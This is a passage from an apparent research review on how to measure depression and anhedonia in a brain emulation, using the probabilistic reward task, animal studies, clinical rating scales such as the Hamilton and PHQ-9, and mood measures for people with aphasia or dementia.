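A low response bias can arise in at least two ways. The reward may mean little to the person, or they may value it but be slow to learn which answer brings it. In *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013) tried to separate the two by fitting a learning model to 392 sessions of the task from 313 people in six datasets.

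The model assumes that players keep a running expectation of what each answer will bring and correct it after every trial:

error = (reward sensitivity × reward) − old expectation

new expectation = old expectation + (learning rate × error)

The reward is 1 if the player wins money and 0 if not. Reward sensitivity is how much a win is worth to the player, and the learning rate is the share of each error that the player uses to update the expectation. The larger the difference in expectation between the two keys, the more the player favours the key with the higher expectation. The table shows how the expectation for the rich answer would grow, on average, in three invented players who win on 75 percent of their correct answers to the rich mouth.

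| | After 10 correct answers | After 50 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 1, learning rate 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Half the sensitivity | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Half the learning rate | 0.30 | 0.69 |

After ten answers, the player who values money less and the player who learns slowly look much alike. After 50, the slow learner has nearly caught up with the first player, while the player who values money less has levelled off at half the first player's value. A tester therefore needs a long session to tell the two apart.

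In this analysis, people with more anhedonia had lower reward sensitivity, but their learning rates did not differ. Depressed patients also seemed to differ from controls more in sensitivity than in learning. The model fitted best when it allowed for players being unsure which mouth they had seen. On average, players seem to have learned mainly that one key paid better, whichever mouth was on the screen.

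Distinguishing low reward sensitivity from a low learning rate would be useful for an emulation, because low sensitivity would look more like anhedonia, while a low learning rate might point to an error in how the simulated connections change with experience. But the evidence for the distinction is fragile. Huys and colleagues found that letting either quantity differ between depressed and healthy people explained the data little better than assuming no difference. A higher value of one can also partly make up for a lower value of the other.

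The estimates are also unreliable for individuals. Dillon, Belleau and colleagues (2024), in *Using Drift Diffusion and RL Models to Disentangle Effects of Depression*, fitted the same model separately to the odd and even trials of depressed adults. The reliability of reward sensitivity between the two sets was about zero. It rose to roughly 0.5 when they compared the first half of a session with the second, which is still too low to judge one person or one emulation with much confidence.

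### Accurate players can earn more without a bias

A player who wants the money need not lean towards the rich key. Pressing it is the better bet when the player is unsure which mouth appeared, but the computer saves missed rewards for later, so a wrong answer usually only delays a payment. Someone with no bias who could tell the mouths apart reasonably well would collect nearly all 40 rewards in a block. Someone who pressed the rich key on every trial would collect the 30 rich rewards and none of the ten lean ones.

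In the student study, students with high depression scores showed no increase in preference for the rich key, yet they won on average 88 of the 90 rich rewards and 29 of the 30 lean ones. Students with few symptoms won almost exactly the same numbers.

Dillon and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Lawlor and colleagues, who gave the task to healthy people and to 258 unmedicated adults with depression. The groups did not differ in response bias, but the healthy people won more money because they were better at telling the mouths apart. In their own study, Dillon and colleagues had usable data from 49 depressed adults in a first session and 44 in a second. Winnings rose with discriminability but were essentially uncorrelated with response bias (−0.02 and 0.01).

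A low bias is therefore not necessarily a sign of anhedonia. A careful player who wants the money may also show a low bias after noticing that accuracy is enough to earn it. If an emulation had a low bias but won as much as the original, its makers would have little reason to conclude that it no longer cared about rewards. But its winnings alone would not show that it did care, since it might answer accurately out of habit or politeness.

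In both studies, the bias was strong in the fastest 30 percent of answers and weak in the rest. The drift-diffusion model explains this with a starting point closer to the rich boundary, so players already lean towards the rich key when the mouth appears. Discriminability depends mostly on the drift rate, which was lower in Lawlor and colleagues' depressed group and in distressed people in the judgement bias task.

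An emulation that always answered slowly might therefore show little bias, however much it wanted the reward. The tester should give it the same instructions about speed as the original and compare answers of similar speed. Unlike in the judgement bias task, a strong starting bias towards one key is expected here, provided that it shifts to the other key when the tester makes that key pay more.

Scores on the task are only moderately stable, though somewhat more so than those on the judgement bias task. Among the 34 people with usable data from both of Dillon and colleagues' sessions, about three and a half weeks apart, test-retest reliability was 0.59 for response bias and 0.49 for discriminability. All of them took an antidepressant or a placebo between the sessions, which may have lowered these figures. In the student study, the growth in bias had a reliability of 0.57 in 25 people.

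Many sessions are also unusable. Dillon and colleagues discarded about a fifth of theirs, mostly because too many presses were very fast or very slow, or because the participant had won too few rewards for the rich mouth. They suspect participants were tired, because they did the task after a long brain scan. Their rules would also suit an emulation. Each block needed at least 80 usable trials and at least twice as many rich rewards as lean ones, since there is no reason for a bias to develop without that imbalance.

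### A weaker effect in a large sample of young people

*Reinforcement Learning and Decision Making in Depression in Adolescents and Young Adults* (Cheng, Moser and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, tested 726 people aged 13 to 31, with two blocks each. Interviewers had diagnosed a current depressive disorder in 121 and found no history of mental illness in 275. The depressed group had a lower response bias, but the standardized difference was only about 0.2, less than a third of the figure from the six pooled studies. The p-value was 0.048, and response bias was one of nine measures on which the team compared the groups.

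The average bias in the whole sample was just 0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.19, so the 0.04 in the second invented block would have been ordinary in this group. If the scores follow a bell curve, more than a third of these young people had a bias below zero. Two blocks may have been too few for a strong preference to develop, which would leave less room for depression to reduce it.

Cheng and colleagues also combined learning with the drift-diffusion model of choice. In their model, participants learn the value of each key, and the difference in value shifts both the starting point and the drift rate. Depressed participants learned the values about as fast as others, but what they had learned shifted their starting point less. The p-value for this smaller shift was 0.01, which is suggestive but would not be significant after a strict correction for nine comparisons. Huys and colleagues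 similarly found that depression affects sensitivity to rewards more than the speed of learning from them.

Anhedonia followed a different pattern from diagnosis. Across the sample of several hundred people, those with more anhedonia had a slightly lower drift rate (a correlation of −0.09), but anhedonia had no detectable link with response bias. Since researchers use response bias as a measure of anhedonia, testers should be cautious about interpreting a low score in an emulation as a sign of anhedonia.

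### Brooding before the test

A few minutes of unpleasant thoughts may lower the score. Schettino, Mastrocesare and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and electrophysiological evidence of reward processing deficits in repetitive negative thinking*, recruited 62 students in Rome with either very low or fairly high scores on a depression questionnaire. Each student did the task twice on the same day, in random order. Before one session, they spent two minutes describing a past or future event that often came to mind against their will, and before the other, they described neutral pictures of things like trees and flowers. One of the two sessions used noses instead of mouths.

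After the unpleasant memory or worry, response bias was lower by 0.16 on average (margin of error 0.08 to 0.25), nearly as large as the drop between the two invented blocks. Discriminability did not change, so the students were probably not just distracted. The two groups did not differ reliably in bias, even after the neutral pictures. Schettino and colleagues suggest that describing the pictures may have lifted the mood of the students with more symptoms. The task may also respond more to what people are thinking about at the time than to how depressed they have been in recent weeks.

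This would matter for an emulation, which might be brooding over the recent news that its body was gone, or over whether its makers would switch it off. A low score could then reflect the past hour's brooding rather than a lasting problem. The tester could give the original and the emulation the same neutral activity before every session, and test the emulation on several days.

Schettino and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the students' scalps. After the unpleasant thoughts, the brain's response to winning was smaller in the students with high depression scores but not in the others. Human evidence so far offers little support for reading an emulation's mood from such signals, though its makers could record its simulated brain activity in far more detail. In *Great Expectations*, Nielson, Keren and colleagues (2020) calculated that a randomly chosen depressed person would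 have a weaker signal of this kind than a randomly chosen healthy person only 61 percent of the time. A two-question questionnaire correctly identifies the depressed person in about 90 percent of such pairs.

### Rats and marmosets

In *Development of a rodent probabilistic reward task*, Der-Avakian, D'Souza and colleagues adapted the human task for rats. This first rat version used tones of different lengths and took about 40 training sessions. In *Empirical validation of a touchscreen probabilistic reward task in rats*, Kangas, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) replaced the tones with lines on a touchscreen. The rat rears up on its hind legs and touches a box on the left for one line length and on the right for the other. In *Translational Assessments of Reward Responsiveness in the Marmoset*, Wooldridge, Bergman and colleagues (2020) then taught almost the same task to four marmosets, small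 monkeys that, like people, rely heavily on vision.

| | People | Rats | Marmosets |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they judge | A mouth of 11.5 or 13 mm | A line of 10.5 or 31.5 cm | A line of 10.5 or 31.5 cm |
| Reward | Usually 5 or 20 cents | 0.1 ml of sweetened condensed milk | 0.15 ml of sweetened condensed milk |
| Schedule | 30 rich and 10 lean rewards in 100 trials | 60 percent of correct rich answers and 20 percent of correct lean ones | Same as for rats |
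| Training | Instructions and a few practice trials | About 15 sessions of 100 trials | About 26 sessions of 100 trials |

The versions for different species share the same task structure, 3:1 imbalance and two formulas. In rats and marmosets, the bias was close to zero when both lines were rewarded equally and grew as the imbalance rose from 2:1 to 4:1, which is good evidence that the score depends on the rewards. A tester could run the same series with an emulation. If its bias rose and fell with the imbalance, the rewards would clearly be influencing its choices, whatever its score was on any one day.

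The animal version differs mostly in what the animals go through. The rats were on restricted food, so the milk probably mattered more to them than 5 cents matters to a student. During training, a wrong answer brought ten seconds of darkness, while people get no sign that they were wrong. The lines are much easier to tell apart than the mouths. The animals had also seen the lines thousands of times by the end of the experiments, so some of their answers may be habits that people do not form in half an hour.

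The marmosets' long training gives a rough idea of how much an emulation with severe aphasia might need. Their sessions lasted about 30 minutes, so they needed around 13 hours to learn the lengths without instructions. A human brain might learn faster, though a damaged copy of one might not. The makers would have to decide whether that much testing was fair to someone who could not agree to it.

To deal with rats that already favoured one side, Kangas and colleagues also began each week with two sessions in which every correct answer earned milk. They then rewarded correct answers more often for the line that the rat was worse at identifying. The same method would suit a single emulation, whose makers could first measure its bias under equal rewards.

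### How stress and drugs change the bias

Stress seems to lower the bias in both rats and people. According to Kangas and colleagues, rats exposed to social defeat (encounters with an aggressive rat) developed a weaker bias than unstressed rats in the version with tones, and a second laboratory found the same. In one dataset that Huys and colleagues analysed, about 80 volunteers did the task with and without the threat of an electric shock. The threat seemed to affect both reward sensitivity and learning rate. But these volunteers did an even harder version of the task, and the model predicted many of their sessions no better than chance.

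Drug effects suggest that dopamine is important to the bias. Amphetamine, which raises dopamine levels, increased the bias in rats in both the tone and line versions of the task. A low dose of pramipexole reduced it in rats and in healthy people. Pramipexole stimulates dopamine receptors, but at low doses it is thought to act mainly on receptors that limit dopamine release, so less dopamine reaches other neurons after a reward. In Huys and colleagues' analysis, the drug slowed learning more than it reduced sensitivity to reward, though this finding comes from one small study.

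An emulation without dopamine might therefore develop little bias, whatever its mood. If its makers had modelled dopamine, they could simulate a dose of amphetamine and check whether the bias rose while discriminability stayed the same. That result would suggest that the dopamine model worked, but the test would involve giving a stimulant to someone who might be able to suffer from it.

Two drugs that can relieve depression quickly also raised the bias in animals. Scopolamine raised it in rats, and ketamine raised it in all four marmosets two hours after an injection of a middle dose. Phencyclidine, which acts on the brain much like ketamine but is not known to relieve depression, did not raise it. The animals were healthy, so these experiments cannot show whether the bias recovers when a depressed animal gets better.

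Kangas and colleagues found that oxycodone, an opioid that can make people feel euphoric, did not raise the bias in rats. The bias may therefore reflect how rewards guide choices more than how good they feel. Huys and colleagues likewise place reward sensitivity closer to wanting a reward than to enjoying it. An emulation with a normal bias might still get no pleasure from the music it earned in the task.

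## Depression rating scales

Researchers could simply ask an emulation whether it enjoys the music it earns. Psychiatrists have standard sets of questions about pleasure and mood, called depression rating scales. The scales also cover guilt, hopelessness and thoughts of suicide, which none of the tasks measures. In an interview, an emulation could explain that it felt it had abandoned its family, or that it dreaded being switched off, which researchers couldn't learn from its key presses.

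For some scales, a clinician interviews the person and rates each symptom, while for others people fill in a questionnaire themselves. The difference matters when something other than depression causes a symptom. A clinician can decide that a patient slept badly because the ward was noisy, but a questionnaire's total includes the bad nights whatever the cause.

| Scale | Who rates | Items and range | Period | Usual reading | Points for sleep, appetite, weight, sex and general bodily symptoms |
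|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton | Clinician | 17 items, 0–52 | Past week | 7 or less is normal; most drug trials require 20 | 14 (27%) |
| Montgomery-Åsberg | Clinician | 10 items, 0–60 | Usually the past week | 10 or less often counts as recovery | 12 (20%) |
| PHQ-9 | The person | 9 items, 0–27 | Two weeks | 10 or more suggests depression | 9 (33%) |
| Beck (second edition) | The person | 21 items, 0–63 | Two weeks | 14 is mild, 20 moderate, 29 severe | 15 (24%) |
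| Snaith-Hamilton (anhedonia) | The person | 14 items, 14–56 or 0–14 | Last few days | Higher means less pleasure | None, but some items concern food and other physical pleasures |
| Dimensional Anhedonia Rating Scale | The person | 17 items, 0–68 | Right now | Lower means less pleasure | None, but one group of items concerns food and drink |

### Scales that clinicians rate

The psychiatrist Max Hamilton published his depression scale in 1960 to measure how patients respond to treatment. *Hamilton Depression Rating Scale (HDRS)* (2011) reprints the form with advice for clinicians, who need 20 to 30 minutes to complete it. For each item, they pick the description that best fits the patient. On guilt, for example, a patient who feels he has let people down gets 1 point, one who broods over past errors gets 2, and one who hears accusing voices gets 4. *Childhood trauma and treatment outcomes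 in short-term psychodynamic and cognitive behavioral therapy* lists the usual severity ranges for the total score: 8–13 is mild depression, 14–18 moderate, 19–22 severe, and 23 or more very severe.

In the same study, four raters watched videos of ten interviews and agreed closely, and the average of their ratings had a reliability of 0.96. By the standard formula, a single rater's reliability would be about 0.86, and it might be lower if each rater held a separate interview. *Screening and Assessment for Psychological Distress among Burn Survivors* cites a meta-analysis in which test-retest reliability ranged from 0.65 to 0.98, and an earlier review that found many of the items poorly designed and concluded that the total score mixes several different things.

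The Montgomery-Åsberg scale has ten items worth up to 6 points each. Clinicians rate the sadness they can see separately from the sadness the patient reports. In an emulation, a large gap between the two ratings would suggest a fault in its simulated face or voice, or in its account of itself.

A clinician's rating still depends heavily on what the patient says. On the Hamilton scale, only the items for slowness and agitation, worth 8 points, are scored almost entirely from observation. If an emulation's answers are unreliable, most of the rating will be too.

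### How well the PHQ-9 detects depression

The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) covers the nine diagnostic symptoms of depression. People rate how often each one has bothered them, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). *Performance evaluation of a novel screening tool for depressive episodes in COMISA* lists 5, 10, 15 and 20 as the thresholds for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe symptoms. The Beck Depression Inventory is longer, with more items on pessimism, self-criticism and feelings of failure. For each item, people choose one of four statements of increasing severity.

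Levis, Benedetti and Thombs (2019) combined the individual records of 17,357 people from 58 studies to see how well the PHQ-9 detects depression. Their group's 2021 update, *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues), covers 44,503 people from 100 studies. The best comparison comes from 47 of these studies, in which people also had a diagnostic interview designed for trained clinicians. A cut-off score of 10 correctly identified 85 percent of the people with depression (the sensitivity) and 85 percent of those without it (the specificity). The 2019 figures were 88 and 85 percent.

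These rates still produce many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people fill in the questionnaire and 100 of them are depressed, roughly the proportion across the 100 studies. Then 85 of those 100 would score 10 or more, but so would 135 of the other 900. Only 39 percent of the people with high scores would be depressed. A low score would be more reliable, since about 98 percent of the people below 10 would not be depressed. Nobody knows what proportion of early emulations would be depressed, but if it were half, the figure for low scores would fall from 98 to 85 percent.

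Testers could also choose a different cut-off. With a cut-off of 5, the questionnaire detects 98 percent of people with depression but wrongly flags 47 percent of the others. Negeri and colleagues see no clinical reason to prefer the cut-off with the best combined accuracy, because the right choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For an emulation, a false alarm might lead to an extra interview, while a missed case could mean months of misery, so a low cut-off seems sensible.

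The PHQ-9 gave fewer false alarms in people aged 60 or over than in younger people, which is somewhat encouraging for testing emulations of old people. Researchers had suspected that such questionnaires work less well in old age.

The main limitation for an emulation is that the interviewers asked about the same nine symptoms as the questionnaire, so the 85 percent figures partly measure whether people describe themselves the same way twice. Someone who misjudged their own mood could give wrong answers to both.

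### How large a change has to be

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal detectable change of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9, Patient Health Questionnaire-8*, worked out how far a person's PHQ-9 score must move before the change is unlikely to be measurement error. They used this formula:

smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

The standard deviation among Wang and colleagues' 42,548 participants was 5.24 points. *Excess Burden of Depression among HIV-Infected Persons Receiving Medical Care* cites a test-retest reliability of 0.84. With that standard deviation, the smallest detectable change would be 5.8 points. Wang and colleagues estimated it at 5.72, or about 6 points in practice. They measured reliability by how closely the nine answers agree within one sitting, because few studies had tested people twice. For hospital inpatients, their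 estimate was 6.48.

If the original scored 4 before the scan and the emulation scores 9, the rise could therefore be due to chance, but a rise to 13 would be hard to dismiss. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, people with depression averaged 13 points and people without it averaged 4, so the typical gap is wider than the margin of error. On the judgement bias task, by contrast, the margin of error is several times the difference that depression predicts.

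### Scales for anhedonia

The Snaith-Hamilton Pleasure Scale has 14 statements such as "I would find pleasure in my hobbies and pastimes". People rate their agreement with each one on four levels, based on the last few days. Some researchers add up the levels, for a total from 14 to 56, and others count disagreements, for a total from 0 to 14. Under the original rule, more than two disagreements meant anhedonia.

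Trøstheim, Eikemo and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Anhedonia in Adults With and Without Mental Illness*, pooled scores from 16,494 people. On the longer scoring range, healthy people averaged 20.2 and people with current depression averaged 33.1. People who had recovered from depression averaged 21.2, which suggests that anhedonia usually lifts with the rest of the illness. The standardized difference between depressed and healthy people was 2.2, more than three times the difference in response bias in the pooled studies of the probabilistic reward task. Part of the scale's advantage over the task arises because doctors ask about loss of pleasure when they diagnose depression.

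The original rule could easily label an emulation anhedonic when it was not depressed. If the emulation could not eat, drink or feel water, it might reasonably disagree that it would enjoy a favourite meal, a favourite drink or a warm bath. Disagreeing with those three items would be enough for the label.

The Dimensional Anhedonia Rating Scale avoids some of this problem because people supply their own examples. *Patient-reported outcome measures for life engagement in mental health* describes how they name at least two rewarding things in each of four areas: hobbies, food and drink, social activities, and sensory experiences. They then rate how much they would enjoy these things right now, and their interest, motivation and effort. An emulation could name things it can still do. The tester should also ask about the original's examples from before the scan, because a depressed emulation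 might struggle to think of anything it likes.

In patients, scores on this scale correlated strongly with another anhedonia scale (−0.79, negative because the two are scored in opposite directions) but only moderately with a measure of depression (−0.37), so it cannot replace a depression scale. Its scores also vary on retesting. In *Diminished hedonic capacity in social activities as a mediator of the link*, the test-retest reliability of the four areas ranged from 0.60 to 0.70. *Temporal Predictions from Anhedonia To Anxiety in Adolescents with Major Depressive Disorder* reports 0.61 for the Snaith-Hamilton scale. These figures are not much higher than the 0.59 for response bias in the reward task.

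### The Hamilton scale without a full body

The Hamilton scale would need the most adapting, because Hamilton designed it for hospital inpatients and gave physical symptoms a lot of weight. The table covers the 17 items, with the three insomnia items in one row.

| Item | Points | Possible problem with an emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood | 4 | A rating of 3 depends on face, posture, voice or weeping, which a simulated body may show badly |
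| Guilt | 4 | It may have unusual but understandable reasons to feel guilty |
| Suicide | 4 | It may have no means of attempting suicide, however much it wants to die |
| Insomnia (early, middle and late) | 6 | It may not sleep, or its makers may set its hours |
| Work and activities | 4 | It may have no job and little to do |
| Slowness | 4 | A lag in the link could look the same |
| Agitation | 4 | Ratings depend on fidgeting, hand-wringing and hair-pulling |
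| Psychological anxiety | 4 | Its fears may be realistic |
| Bodily anxiety | 4 | It may have no heart to race and no skin to sweat |
| Appetite and digestion | 2 | It may not eat |
| Energy and aches | 2 | It may have no muscles to ache, though it could still feel exhausted |
| Sexual and menstrual symptoms | 2 | Lost interest may come from missing hormones |
| Preoccupation with health | 4 | Its complaints may be accurate reports of faults |
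| Weight loss | 2 | It may have no weight; raters enter a 3 for "not assessed", which must stay out of the total |
| Insight | 2 | It would get a point for blaming something other than depression, and a software fault might really be the cause |

On the later, 52-point form, sleep, appetite, energy and aches, sexual symptoms and weight account for 14 points, and bodily anxiety accounts for another 4. If the emulation communicated only by text, the clinician would also be unable to rate agitation, worth 4 points, leaving at most 30. UNC CFAR's *Hamilton Depression Rating Scale (HDRS)*, a transcription of the 1960 items, has the same 14 bodily points but a total of 48, because its maximum ratings for agitation and bodily anxiety are lower.

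The invented example below shows what can happen to the 14 bodily points.

| | Other items (of 38) | Bodily items (of 14) | Total (of 52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original during a depression | 14 | 7 | 21 |
| Emulation in the same mood, with missing functions scored as no symptom | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Contented emulation, with missing functions scored as symptoms | 3 | 10 | 13 |

The original would count as severely depressed and could enter a drug trial. The emulation feels just as bad but scores 7 points lower, so its depression looks moderate. The contented emulation gets 6 points because it never sleeps, 2 because it does not eat, 2 because it has no sexual interest and 3 because it spends less than three hours a day on activities. If two clinics used different rules for scoring missing functions, the miserable emulation and the contented one could score only one point apart.

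Dropping the bodily items separates the two much better, with 14 points against 3, but the old cut-offs no longer apply. The simplest correction is to multiply them by 38/52, which lowers the trial cut-off from 20 to 14.6 and the upper limit of normal from 7 to 5.1. The depressed emulation now narrowly misses the trial cut-off, although the original met it in the same mood. The correction fails because the original had half of the possible bodily points but only 37 percent of the others. Someone with mostly mental symptoms would have the opposite problem. With 16 points on the other items and 3 on the bodily ones, they would miss the cut-off on the full scale but meet it on the shortened one.

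Removing the sleep, tiredness and appetite items from the PHQ-9 would remove an even larger share of the points, a third of the total. A proportional cut-off would then be 6.7 out of 18.

Some bodily items might still be worth asking about. An emulated brain might need sleep, and it could presumably feel hungry, tired or short of breath if the areas that produce those feelings were running. A clinician could record these feelings separately and compare them with how the emulation felt in its first days. If it slept well for a month and then began to wake early, that might be a real symptom of depression.

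### Work, guilt and worries about health

Several other items assume an ordinary life. Clinicians give 3 points for work and activities to anyone who spends less than three hours a day on a job or hobbies, and 4 to someone who has stopped working because of the present illness. UNC CFAR's transcription specifies that only the present illness counts, so a careful rater would not give an emulation 4 points just for having no job. But the rater would still need some way to measure interest. The rater could offer the emulation a fixed choice of activities each day and record how many it takes up, and do the same with the original person before the scan.

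Guilt is harder to adapt. An emulation might feel guilty that the original had died, or that its upkeep was using up the family's money, and neither belief would be a delusion. It might also feel no guilt about something the original did, because it saw that as another person's act. The clinician could ask how much time it spent on guilty thoughts, whether it could put them aside, and whether it blamed itself for things that nobody could have prevented.

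Frequent complaints and requests for help score 3 points on the health item. An emulation that kept reporting gaps in its vision might be right. Its makers should check for a fault before rating the complaint as a symptom, and a correct complaint should score 0. An emulation that kept worrying after engineers had found and fixed the fault would be more like the patients Hamilton had in mind.

A longer, 21-item form includes an item on feelings of unreality and nihilistic ideas, worth up to 4 points. An emulation could score points on this item by truthfully saying that it has no body, a claim that may be a sign of severe illness in a human patient. The four extra items describe the type of depression and do not belong in the severity score, though some people wrongly include them, according to the 2011 guide to the form.

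Clinicians need to respond to thoughts of suicide whatever the total score. An emulation that asked its makers to switch it off might be depressed, or it might hold a considered view that the original person held before the scan. The clinician would have to explore its reasons, and a score of 2 out of 4 would summarise its answer poorly.

### Whose past week?

On its first day, an emulation has no past week of its own. If a clinician asked how it had slept lately, it would presumably describe the original's last nights before the scan, which might have been very bad if the original was terminally ill. A high score on the first day could therefore accurately describe the original's final illness.

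Questions about the present moment, like those in the Dimensional Anhedonia Rating Scale, are the best choice at the start. Testers could add the Hamilton scale after one week and the PHQ-9 after two, measured in the emulation's own time. For an emulation running at a tenth of normal speed, two weeks would take 20 calendar weeks. Time spent paused should not count. If its makers restored the emulation from an earlier copy, it would have no memory of the days since that copy was made, so someone would need to tell it which days the questions covered.

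### Why a changed scale needs new norms

A score means little unless researchers know how people with and without depression usually score on exactly the same questions. Even small changes to a questionnaire can matter. *Psychiatric health of Icelandic adults 40 years or older* cites studies that put the best cut-off for the Icelandic PHQ-9 at 11 or 12 rather than 10. Dropping the question about self-harm barely affects results in the general population, because few people have such thoughts. That would not justify dropping it for an emulation, because its makers would particularly need to know if it had thoughts of self-harm.

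Researchers deliberately shortened the Hamilton scale to seven items, MDedge reports, keeping those that depressed patients most often had and that changed most with treatment. These items carry 26 of the full scale's 52 points, and the researchers lowered the limit for recovery from 7 to 3. In a trial, 40 percent of patients rated on the short version recovered, against 49 percent of those rated on the full one. The difference could be due to chance, or the new limit could be a little strict. The short version would still not solve the emulation's problem, because 6 of its 26 points are for bodily anxiety and general bodily symptoms.

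Physical illness raises the same difficulty. Someone recovering from severe burns may sleep badly because of pain, eat little and feel exhausted without being depressed. Scales of pleasure have this problem too. *Determining cut-off values and predictors for the Snaith–Hamilton Pleasure Scale* reports a best cut-off of 29.5 for 160 hospital patients in Taiwan and 23.5 for 412 students. Trøstheim and colleagues' chronic pain patients averaged 24.1, so the student cut-off would flag a typical one for low pleasure, even though that score is well below the cut-off for hospital patients.

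The questionnaire may still work well despite bodily symptoms, at least in people with brain damage. *Predictive Validity of the Patient Health Questionnaire‐9 for Depression in Poststroke Patients* pooled nine studies with 1,469 patients and found a sensitivity of 84 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, as good as in other people. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Mental Health Screening Tools After Mild Traumatic Brain Injury* found 86 and 83 percent in 499 people. But sensitivity in the individual stroke studies ranged from 51 to 92 percent, so the average is a poor guide to how well the questionnaire will work in a new group. These patients also still had bodies that needed food and sleep. An emulation might have no bodily symptoms at all, and studies of patients can't show how that would affect the scores.

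Researchers would need to test many emulations to set new norms for them, because a handful would not give a usable cut-off. The 100 studies of the PHQ-9 had a median of 194 participants, 28 of them depressed, and the best cut-off still ranged from 3 to 18 when researchers picked it separately in each study.

Until there are more emulations, the best standard for comparison is again the person who is scanned. In the months before the scan, that person could complete both the full scale and the adapted one every few weeks and have a clinical interview each time.

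## Asking about mood when language is impaired

An emulation with damaged language might not understand the questions on a rating scale, or might understand them but be unable to answer. The closest human evidence comes from people with aphasia, dementia or severe paralysis. Aphasia impairs language, and dementia usually impairs memory as well. People paralyzed by locked-in syndrome are fully conscious but cannot speak, and often can move only their eyes. An emulation with any of these problems might seem silent, so its makers would need to find out how much it understood before deciding how to ask about its mood.

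Clinicians already have to assess mood in people with severe brain injuries, and they have few good tools for it. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of mood and depression measures*, examined 19 studies of 25 scales, with 2,914 participants. They could not recommend any self-report scale for people with severe problems in thinking and communication, because researchers had rarely tested the scales on such people. Many participants classified as severely injured could answer questions over the phone or return a form by post, because researchers had classified them by how severe the injury was at the time, not by how well they could communicate afterwards.

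Rose and colleagues tentatively recommend two scales that someone other than the patient fills in, the Stroke Aphasic Depression Questionnaire and the Aphasic Depression Rating Scale. Their recommendation is based on one study of 25 people with aphasia, which was severe or very severe in only five of them.

### Scales that other people fill in

The Stroke Aphasic Depression Questionnaire has 21 questions for a carer about the person's behaviour in the past week. Examples in Strokengine's *Stroke Aphasic Depression Questionnaire* include whether the person had weeping spells, refused meals or took sleeping tablets. Each answer scores 0 to 3. A shorter form keeps the ten questions that best separated people with high scores on other depression questionnaires from those with low scores, and takes about two minutes.

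The version for hospital staff shows how to adapt such questions to a disability. Staff rate whether the patient indicated aches and pains, since someone with aphasia may be unable to complain of them. They also rate whether the patient took care of their appearance as far as they physically could.

The Aphasic Depression Rating Scale is for clinicians. According to Strokengine's *Aphasic Depression Rating Scale*, its nine items come from the Hamilton scale, the Montgomery-Åsberg scale and others, and the maximum score is 32. The Signs of Depression Scale is simpler, with six yes-or-no items.

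To find out whether these scales work, researchers need another way to tell who is depressed. The usual way is an interview, which people with severe aphasia cannot complete. Many researchers have therefore tested the scales on people who can still talk. *The utility of the Stroke Aphasia Depression Questionnaire (SADQ)* (2004) compared the ten-question form with a self-report questionnaire in 65 stroke patients without significant aphasia. Rose and colleagues review a study in which Bennett and colleagues started with 100 stroke patients, but only the 79 without communication problems filled in the questionnaire used as the standard.

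*Depression in Hospitalised Aphasic Stroke Patients* (Lim and Chan, 2026) is the largest study of patients who did have aphasia. Lim and Chan searched the records of 236 people in a Singapore hospital, including 27 whom a psychiatrist had diagnosed with a mood disorder. The ten-question hospital form identified 15 of the 27 and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 209. The table compares this result with others.

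| Scale and cut-off | Patients | Standard | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke Aphasic Depression Questionnaire, hospital form, 6 of 30 | 79 without communication problems | Their own answers to a questionnaire | 100% | 78% |
| Same form, 7 of 30 | 236 with aphasia | Psychiatrist's diagnosis, made after the screening | 56% | 96% |
| Signs of Depression Scale, 4 of 6 | 145 with aphasia | Psychiatrist's diagnosis, made after the screening | 60% | 95% |
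| Signs of Depression Scale, 2 of 6 | 53 with communication problems | Diagnostic interview, apparently with relatives | 74% | 40% |
| Aphasic Depression Rating Scale, 9 of 32 | 80, of whom 59 had aphasia | Psychiatrist's diagnosis | 83% | 71% |

In the Singapore study, the psychiatrist considered the screening results when making the diagnosis, which probably makes the scales look more accurate than they are. The psychiatrist also couldn't interview patients in the ordinary way, and relied on observation, brain scans and reports from family and staff. Both the scale and the diagnosis could easily miss a patient who felt wretched but showed few outward signs.

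Lim and Chan found a low rate of mood disorders, 11 percent, and acknowledge that they may have missed cases. They suspect that earlier researchers found higher rates because they mistook apathy for depression. Nobody can tell which rates are right without a better standard.

Results for the Signs of Depression Scale varied widely between studies. In the Singapore study, a randomly chosen patient with a mood disorder would score higher than one without about 80 percent of the time. In the Dutch study of 53 patients, by van Dijk and colleagues, the figure was 58 percent, only slightly better than the 50 percent expected by chance.

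Results also depend on who fills in the form. Rose and colleagues describe a study by Lightbody and colleagues in which nurses rated 71 stroke patients on this scale and carers rated 30. Nurses flagged 46 percent as depressed and carers 73 percent, while a diagnostic interview found depression in 35 percent. Carers missed few depressed patients but wrongly flagged about two-thirds of those who were not depressed. If an emulation's engineers rated it one month and its family rated it the next, the scores could differ even if its mood had not changed.

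### Combining an observer with the patient

To complete the Cornell Scale for Depression in Dementia, a clinician interviews someone who knows the patient well and then talks with the patient, who does not have to answer any standard questions (*Social robotics to support older people with dementia*). The clinician rates 19 symptoms from 0 to 2, for a total of up to 38. The scale could suit an emulation that can chat a little but cannot remember how it felt last week, because the informant can describe that week.

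*Depression in Alzheimer's Disease* reports that a panel of experts preferred this scale for patients with dementia. The evidence is best for mild cases. According to the trial plan *WHEDA study*, Lam and colleagues tested 88 outpatients and found that a cut-off of 7 gave a sensitivity of 92 percent and a specificity of 80 percent in those with mild dementia. In another study, its correlation with the Montgomery-Åsberg scale was 0.93 in mild dementia and 0.74 in more severe dementia. Clinicians score the Montgomery-Åsberg scale partly from what the patient says, so it becomes a worse standard as language fails.

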